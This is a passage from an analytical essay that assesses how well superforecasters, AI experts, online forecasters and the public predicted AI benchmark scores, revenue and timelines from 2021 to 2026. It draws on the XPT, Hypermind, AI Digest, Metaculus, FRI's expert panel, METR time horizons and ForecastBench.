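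In a comment on Ajeya and Piper's article, Lukas Finnveden lists further arguments that participants gave for low training costs: costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, large companies were cutting budgets, and a shortage of data would lead to smaller models. He also reports that experts began with much higher forecasts than superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs a little. Finnveden thought the experts' first forecasts were already too low and the revised ones much worse. If discussion had the same effect on the benchmark questions, the experts' final probabilities understate how well they would have done alone.

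Some teams were cautious about experts' forecasts that AI milestones would come soon, because people in AI had made bold predictions for about 75 years and had usually been too optimistic. Several named the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. Other teams drew the opposite lesson from more recent history, in which machine learning had repeatedly reached milestones sooner than expected. The teams disagreed partly about which period of the past to use as a guide, which the later section on reference classes discusses.

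Participants had discussed the possibility that they were underestimating AI progress, as it turned out they were. One team wrote that "the majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". It thought there were probably bottlenecks that more data and computing power could not overcome, but it saw a fair chance that there were none.

Discussion seems to have affected the two groups differently. On a question about when a single AI system would pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning a difficult video game, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' grew by 35%. Only nine experts answered, so one or two people changing their minds could account for the growth. More than thirty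 superforecasters answered, so their convergence is less likely to be due to chance, though it may reflect deference to one another just as well as good arguments.

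## Other contests on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2026

Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in the XPT, but the tournament alone can't show whether nearly everyone who forecast AI at the time made the same mistake. Other contests help answer this. Their participants were mostly paid forecasters, users of public forecasting sites or people who follow AI closely. The organisers did not select for superforecaster status, so these contests test only indirectly whether superforecasters' skills carry over to AI.

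### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor whose verdict on the XPT appears above, started his contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people took part. In his later review, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt calls them superforecasters, but he uses the word for any generalist with a strong record. They were skilled forecasters, though not superforecasters in the strict sense.

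Participants forecast the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth measures robustness, meaning how often a system still labels small pictures correctly after someone has altered them to fool it. The results after the first year were:

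| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Robustness on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The scores on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The other two fell inside, near the edges. Steinhardt found it worrying that capabilities had advanced faster than expected and robustness more slowly, since robustness is closer to safety. A gap of 3.8 points on a single benchmark is weak evidence for such a pattern, but it shows that the forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

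Much of the MATH error was due to luck. The Minerva paper came out within a day of the deadline, and if it had appeared a few days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But timing doesn't explain the errors in the longer forecasts. The same forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva nearly reached their 2025 figure three years early.

The contest also had weaknesses that might explain poor forecasts. The prize money was about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, who published his forecasts, said he would have given more weight to high scores on MATH if the site had let him combine several curves. But he thought the result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

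Steinhardt could check these explanations better against another forecast. He had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using software that allowed any shape of distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%, which Minerva reached four years early. Low pay and a clumsy interface therefore can't be the whole explanation. The forecasters also had little evidence to use, because few systems had attempted MATH by mid-2021. They could have looked at how scores changed on other benchmarks just after those were introduced. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

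Steinhardt believed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. The high forecasts for MATH had surprised him, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But none of these researchers had recorded a forecast, so he was comparing the forecasters' numbers with what researchers had said in conversation.

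### The second round

By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell within the Hypermind forecasters' range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Missing one language benchmark was an improvement on missing both, but their calibration was still poor.

Forecasters could have avoided the error on MMLU. In July 2022, when Hypermind's median forecast for the following year was 72.5%, Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%. The question stayed open for another month. One reader wondered whether old forecasts that nobody had updated were holding the median down. A participant in both this contest and the XPT thought that Hypermind's traders were less well informed, and suspected that showing the current score on the page drew ignorant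 forecasters' estimates towards that score.

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts in the second round after seeing the poor results of the first. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Metaculus forecasters, who were slightly more optimistic about progress, did a little better. Two questions are too few to establish calibration, but Steinhardt also published his reasoning, and most of the sources of improvement he listed did contribute. He mainly overlooked that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

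He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally the Hypermind forecasters. The XPT's questions were about 2024, not 2023, so he had to judge its participants against Metaculus's newer forecasts instead of actual results. That part of the ranking was provisional, although the later XPT results are consistent with it.

After seeing where the experts ranked, he came to think that they forecast reasonably well when they give formal probabilities and have some incentive to be right. He attributed his low opinion of them a year earlier to informal hallway remarks. This gives anyone comparing experts with superforecasters a reason to distrust interview quotations as evidence of what experts would forecast.

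Soon after the second deadline, a paper reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed over whether such a result would count in later rounds. One pointed to a rule against calculators announced in early 2022, while another could find no such rule in the wording of the Metaculus question. The score is almost 15 points above 69.6%, a gap larger than many of the errors in these contests, so how the rules are interpreted could change which forecasters look accurate.

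### AI Digest's survey for 2025

The people in the next contest followed AI much more closely. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest found most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X, and selected none of them for forecasting accuracy.

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI wrote with the survey's organisers, reports that about 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Some experienced forecasters took part, but the respondents were mostly junior AI professionals and enthusiasts who expected rapid progress.

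The last column of the table shows the rise the median respondent expected as a percentage of the rise that occurred, both measured from the starting value AI Digest gave. A figure below 100% means the median forecast was too low.

| Indicator, end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
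| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

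The median forecasts on benchmarks were much closer to the results than those in Steinhardt's first round. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error on that question.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, though fewer than four in ten did so on any question. These ranges contained the result an average of 81% of the time across the five benchmarks, close to the 80% expected with good calibration, but 58% of the time for revenue.

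The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of when the survey ran. In December 2024, while it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, twelve times the previous best. According to Binksmith and colleagues, that score already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30 points too low among people who responded before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who responded after it. Combining the two groups cancelled most of the error. The review's writer also forecast too high, expecting a score clearly above 50%.

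The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high for a similar reason. Some respondents noted that AI companies compete hard on this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Both were sensible reasons to expect a high score.

By contrast, forecasts for Cybench were too low, partly because the organiser, AI Digest, told respondents that the best score was 35%. It didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Many respondents also expected companies to withhold high scores on this hacking test to avoid scrutiny, but the companies published them. Forecasting benchmark scores therefore requires predicting what companies will disclose as well as what their systems can do.

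The revenue question also used an outdated starting value. The $4.7 billion figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true combined rate at the end of the year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached, so most of the error came from growth that was faster than nearly anyone expected. Respondents also expected a large rise in public concern about technology, but the rise was small.

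AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger its models pose. The median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers graded all three "yes". These medians have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The score falls to 0.14 without the weapons question, whose grading involved a judgement call. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

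Respondents who thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasts of very fast progress, shared their names and came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. But according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, each did worst relative to others on a question where he had overestimated progress, either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

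Metaculus put the same questions to its users, who also overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks. In its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the community forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified (90.2%), FrontierMath (59.8%) and RE-Bench (1.22), almost exact for OSWorld (72%), and too low for Cybench (73.9%) and revenue ($20.6 billion). Some of these forecasts may date from well after AI Digest's survey closed, so the two groups are hard to compare.

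### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Results from a single contest with a handful of questions can be misleading. Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast, offers a larger sample. Its community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent entries. Its "Metaculus Prediction" gives more weight to users with good records, so it relies more on proven forecasting skill, although it does not depend on superforecaster status.

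Metaculus (2023) reviewed every AI question on its site that had resolved by then. There were 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 questions about a number or date, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. On the yes-or-no questions, the community's Brier score was 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction's was 0.182, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. For numbers and dates, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier penalties for every possible question of the form "will the value be below x?" The community scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the permitted range.

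Critics had called the yes-or-no results close to chance. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores poorly when outcomes are very uncertain. In its simulation, a community whose probabilities were exactly right would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. This answers the criticism that the forecasts were badly calibrated, but it doesn't show that they were very informative. Metaculus was also evaluating its own forecasts, as a reader pointed out when asking for the data.

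*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, from July 2021, tested whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little, which neither kind of score shows. Using the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, it found weak, inconclusive evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. Forecasters in the XPT and in Steinhardt's first round had expected less than occurred.

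*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) helps to reconcile these results. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. For each question with a numerical answer, Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast at which the result fell. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Across all the questions they were consistent with an even spread, but this was because opposite errors offset each other. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

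The overestimates are a somewhat uncertain guide to how well forecasters understood AI progress. Part of the computing category concerned a ranking of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI work. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Forecasters could have been wrong about both and still have had a good sense of how fast AI was improving. But people who expected everything connected with AI to grow slowly would not have made these errors.

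Forecasts in this tournament were also less informative than usual for the site. Their average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly scores zero. Prize money evidently did not make up for the difficulty of the questions. Metaculus had earlier given 34 questions to a mixture of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.766 on the 11 numerical questions, and their forecasts showed no sign of bias. Combining forecasting skill with subject knowledge may have helped, but the questions were different and may have been easier.

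### Whether underprediction has faded

Forecasts of benchmark scores improved between 2022 and 2025, but the forecasters also changed. Steinhardt's paid generalists missed badly in the first round and partly corrected themselves in the second. AI Digest's respondents knew more about AI and had two more years of rapid progress to learn from. The best evidence that experience helps comes from Steinhardt himself, who raised his expectations after one bad year and then forecast well, though on only two questions. The reaction to o3 suggests that people can also adjust their forecasts too much after a surprise.

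Astral Codex Ten claims that top human forecasters and the best AI forecasting systems have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, one forecast gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year (these are a small set of famous open questions in mathematics). The post also reports that some experts argue the misses since 2022 may amount to a single correlated error. Neither view fits 2025 well, when the median respondent to AI Digest's survey was close on two benchmarks, too high on a third and far too low on revenue.

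AI Digest's 2026 survey closed on 25 January, but its results are not yet known because its questions concern the state of affairs on 31 December. Several forecasters have already said that progress early in the year was faster than they expected, particularly in software. The usual measure is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* concerns a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest horizon at 50% success was about five hours. The forecaster's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, which was already above the long-run trend but soon looked too low. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise reports that coding progress over the previous three to five months was faster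 than the project's staff had expected.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about things AI would not do that year. By August, one of them seemed to have failed: that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. These reports are self-selected, and people may be more likely to write about a forecast that has proved wrong than about one that is on course.

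The 2026 survey also includes a question on how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. Manifold has a prediction market that copies the question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*. The traders' median was between 3.5 and 4 months, and they gave an 18% chance to a doubling time below three months and a 5% chance to one above seven months.

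## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The XPT had few AI specialists, and the other contests on AI benchmarks did not select for superforecasters. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys far more specialists than the XPT did and puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters. FRI began the surveys in June 2025, runs them roughly once a month and plans to continue through 2028. Most of the questions concern 2030 or later, but a few of the forecasts can already be checked against events. FRI has asked one question twice, nine months apart, which shows how each group revised its answer.

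### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

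LEAP's experts are stronger specialists than the XPT's, but 55% of them are economists or policy researchers. The "median expert" may therefore be someone who studies the effects of AI and has never built an AI system. FRI finds that the fields mostly agree; their mix would matter much more if they didn't. FRI compared every pair of fields on each question about AI progress, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, so any real differences between the fields are probably small.

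Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title in the IARPA tournament, and the rest qualified through Good Judgment's public site. The public sample has about 1,400 people, most of whom were engaged participants in earlier studies. FRI weights their answers to match the US population.

Not every panelist answers every survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Effort also differs between the groups. Murphy and colleagues report that 47% of superforecasters' written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, some of their advantage may come from working harder on each answer, which was also a problem in the original tournaments.

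### Agreement between the groups

In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress. The public expected less progress than either group. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

People within a group disagree with each other much more than the groups do, so you learn little about what someone expects from AI by knowing whether they are a superforecaster or an expert. A quarter of experts expect drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expect them to earn less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in expert forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from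 each expert's own uncertainty.

FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in Wave 4, run in November and December 2025, experts again tended to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. Since then, superforecasters have expected faster progress than experts on several prominent questions. The table combines a Wave 4 result with later ones from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* and FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

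| Median forecast of the year | Wave | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 4 | 2033 | 2032 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 5 | 2028 | 2030 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 8 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 8 | 2047 | 2050 |

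In the XPT, superforecasters expected a general AI system 14 years later than AI experts did. In LEAP, superforecasters no longer look like the more cautious group, although the two definitions of such a system are too different for a strict comparison. LEAP's definition requires a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

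Superforecasters were also more worried than experts in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

Wave 10 followed in June and July. Both groups estimated that the average US chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

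Agreement does not show that either group is right. FRI's posts on Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10 give no accuracy scores by group, so for now the evidence on accuracy comes from individual questions.

### The first forecasts to fail

In Wave 4, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hardest tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the forecast for 2030 about five years early.

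The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) cautions that later scores may be lower because the problems on the platform change. But FRI counts the best result achieved, so the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%. FRI concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, as both groups had on three benchmarks in the XPT.

The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best single score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, while the number of problems that at least one of these models could solve rose by only two.

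A model that solves five of 15 problems could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%, by a standard 95% interval. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above the experts' forecast for 2026, so their forecast was too low, but we can't say by how much. FRI's post does not give a superforecaster median for 2026, so we can't tell whether superforecasters did better. The top quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

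In Wave 9 the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. FRI did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models, but people who expected governments to act soon were closer to right than the formal result suggests.

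### METR's time horizon

In Wave 8, FRI asked about METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

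Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, s measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which that chance is 80%.

The 80% horizon can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures give an s of about 0.58, which is a shallow curve. On the same curve, the model would have about a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A model can therefore complete many long tasks and still fail too often on short ones to be dependable.

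When the Wave 8 survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. FRI asked what it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The public's median was already too low, with nearly eight months of the year left. The other two medians will also be too low if the best horizon rises by more than about 13%. Those two groups had expected it to more than double in eight months, but most of the rise they expected came within three weeks. Their medians are only six minutes apart, so this question can't show which group is better at forecasting AI.

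The question about eight-hour tasks may show which group is more accurate. Superforecasters expected AI to complete these tasks with 80% success by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The Mythos result is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours, so the superforecasters' date currently looks better.

In mid-August 2026, the Mythos result was still the latest addition to METR's tracker. METR published a larger update on 20 November. That day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Changing the tasks can change the measured horizon even if the model stays the same, so FRI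 will have to decide which version to use to resolve its question.

The measure is also noisy. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. This is a smaller problem for the 80% horizon that LEAP asked about because, as Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the existing tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at that success rate.

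Equal percentage increases in the horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the increase from 1.5 to 3 hours is probably a real gain in ability.

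The horizon is a more doubtful guide to ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that on real work inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Newsroom America reports that in METR's own November tests, AI systems designed evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A forecaster could be right about METR's horizon and still be far too optimistic about automation. This is a good reason for caution about what the forecasts imply, but it does not excuse the low medians, because FRI asked about the horizon itself.

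### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

LEAP has also asked when AI will overtake superforecasters at forecasting. The test is ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced to score AI systems on a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. It has two kinds of question. A computer generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and economic statistics, while "market" questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other forecasting sites.

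In Wave 5, whose results FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment objects to calling superforecasters optimistic about AI because of this forecast, since many of them also thought that a win would mean little. They noted that the benchmark has many questions on weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps a machine. One superforecaster added that if FRI tests enough systems, some system will eventually beat the score by luck.

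Superforecasters are arguably the domain experts on this question, since it is about forecasting. They may have predicted an earlier date because they know how the benchmark works and how hard its questions are. If so, their prediction is weak evidence that general forecasting skill transfers to AI.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. In early 2026, the closest AI system had scored almost 50% worse than the superforecasters on those questions.

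"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". FRI tested whether it could rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a real lead for superforecasters that the benchmark has too little data to confirm.

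Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer, replied in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the superforecasters' score dates from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. FRI acknowledges the problem. It adjusts Brier scores for the questions' estimated difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

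Suppose superforecasters averaged 0.09 on the 2024 questions and an AI system averages 0.07 on the 2026 questions. The two are equally good if the newer questions are easier by 0.02, but the superforecasters are better if the difference is 0.03. So when scores are this close, a small error in estimated difficulty can reverse the ranking.

Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, though they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. Teamwork and updating mattered a lot in the original tournaments, so the 2024 score probably understates what superforecasters can do. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought the benchmark gave humans an unfair advantage by comparing a single model with the median of a group of people. In the XPT, the median did far better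 than individual forecasters.

The most damaging objection is that a system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the current market price, which forecasters are shown. Good Judgment cites an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared every forecaster on the August leaderboard with the price they had received. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

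Cassi's higher rank on market questions does not show that it has better judgement than superforecasters, because neither has clearly improved on the market price. The result also weakens Good Judgment's case, since the superforecasters did not clearly beat the price either, at least under FRI's conditions.

Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions avoid the problem of the old baseline. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four such quarterly contests on Metaculus, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's professional forecasters led the AI systems in all four, and the gap was largest in the last. Not all of these professionals are superforecasters in the strict sense. The last contest also ended a year before FRI's announcement, so the AI systems may have caught up since.

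FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That would remove the objection about the age of the 2024 forecasts, but the objection about teamwork would remain unless FRI lets the superforecasters work together. On present evidence, the best AI systems are close to the 2024 superforecasters on this set of questions. If an AI system clearly outperforms them before 2028, all three groups in LEAP will have predicted too late a date, though the superforecasters' prediction will have been the closest.

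### How views changed between Waves 1 and 8

The question FRI repeated uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 covers changes as large as the rise of humans. Participants assigned a probability to each level that AI might reach by 2040, and FRI used these probabilities to calculate an average expected level.

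| Group | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often rated as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in the first survey to "technology of the century" by the eighth.

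The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the averages for experts and superforecasters from the 264 people who completed both surveys, so the shift came from people changing their answers, not from a change in who answered. People who stay for nine months may be more interested in AI than those who leave, so the shift might not hold for the full panel.

It is harder to say whether they learned anything. AI advanced quickly in those months, often faster than forecasters had expected, so it was reasonable to raise estimates. Superforecasters had started lower and had more reason to move. But FRI published the first results in November 2025, and superforecasters could have moved towards the experts because they had read the experts' views. Either explanation would account for the change, and nobody will know until 2040 whether it made the forecasts more accurate.

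Individual forecasts also moved a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. If everyone had responded to the same evidence in the same way, few people would have moved down that far. Some of this movement may be noise, since people seldom give the same number when they answer a difficult question twice.

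The Richter question is the only direct evidence of a change within the panel, because FRI's medians for ForecastBench, eight-hour tasks and general AI each come from a single wave. Superforecasters' earlier dates on those questions may mean that they have become more confident about AI since 2025, or that they expected rapid progress on these particular measures all along. Asking the same people the eight-hour question again would help to distinguish between these explanations.

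### The three-scenario question

LEAP's most criticized question was about the state of AI at the end of 2030. FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday.

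Critics objected that someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable answer to choose, and that calling such large gains "slow" might raise people's estimates. One of the survey's designers replied that FRI had asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. This suggests that participants disagreed about what AI could do in 2025, and that two people who gave the same answer may have expected very different futures.

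A second objection concerned how FRI reported the answers. The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. But FRI had asked the experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was.

The expected share of panelists who choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability that it is the most popular choice. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AI will advance so far that 40% of panelists choose "rapid", more than choose either alternative, and a 40% chance that only 10% choose it. The expected share is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%, but the forecaster thinks "rapid" has a 60% chance of being the most popular choice. The share and the probability are guaranteed to be equal only if the panelists all agree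 in every possible future.

FRI accepted the point and by early December 2025 had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The designer still defended the method because it lets FRI reward forecasts on questions with no objective answer. But the method partly measures intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well people predict what other forecasters will say. A superforecaster could do well on it by understanding the panel, without knowing much about AI.

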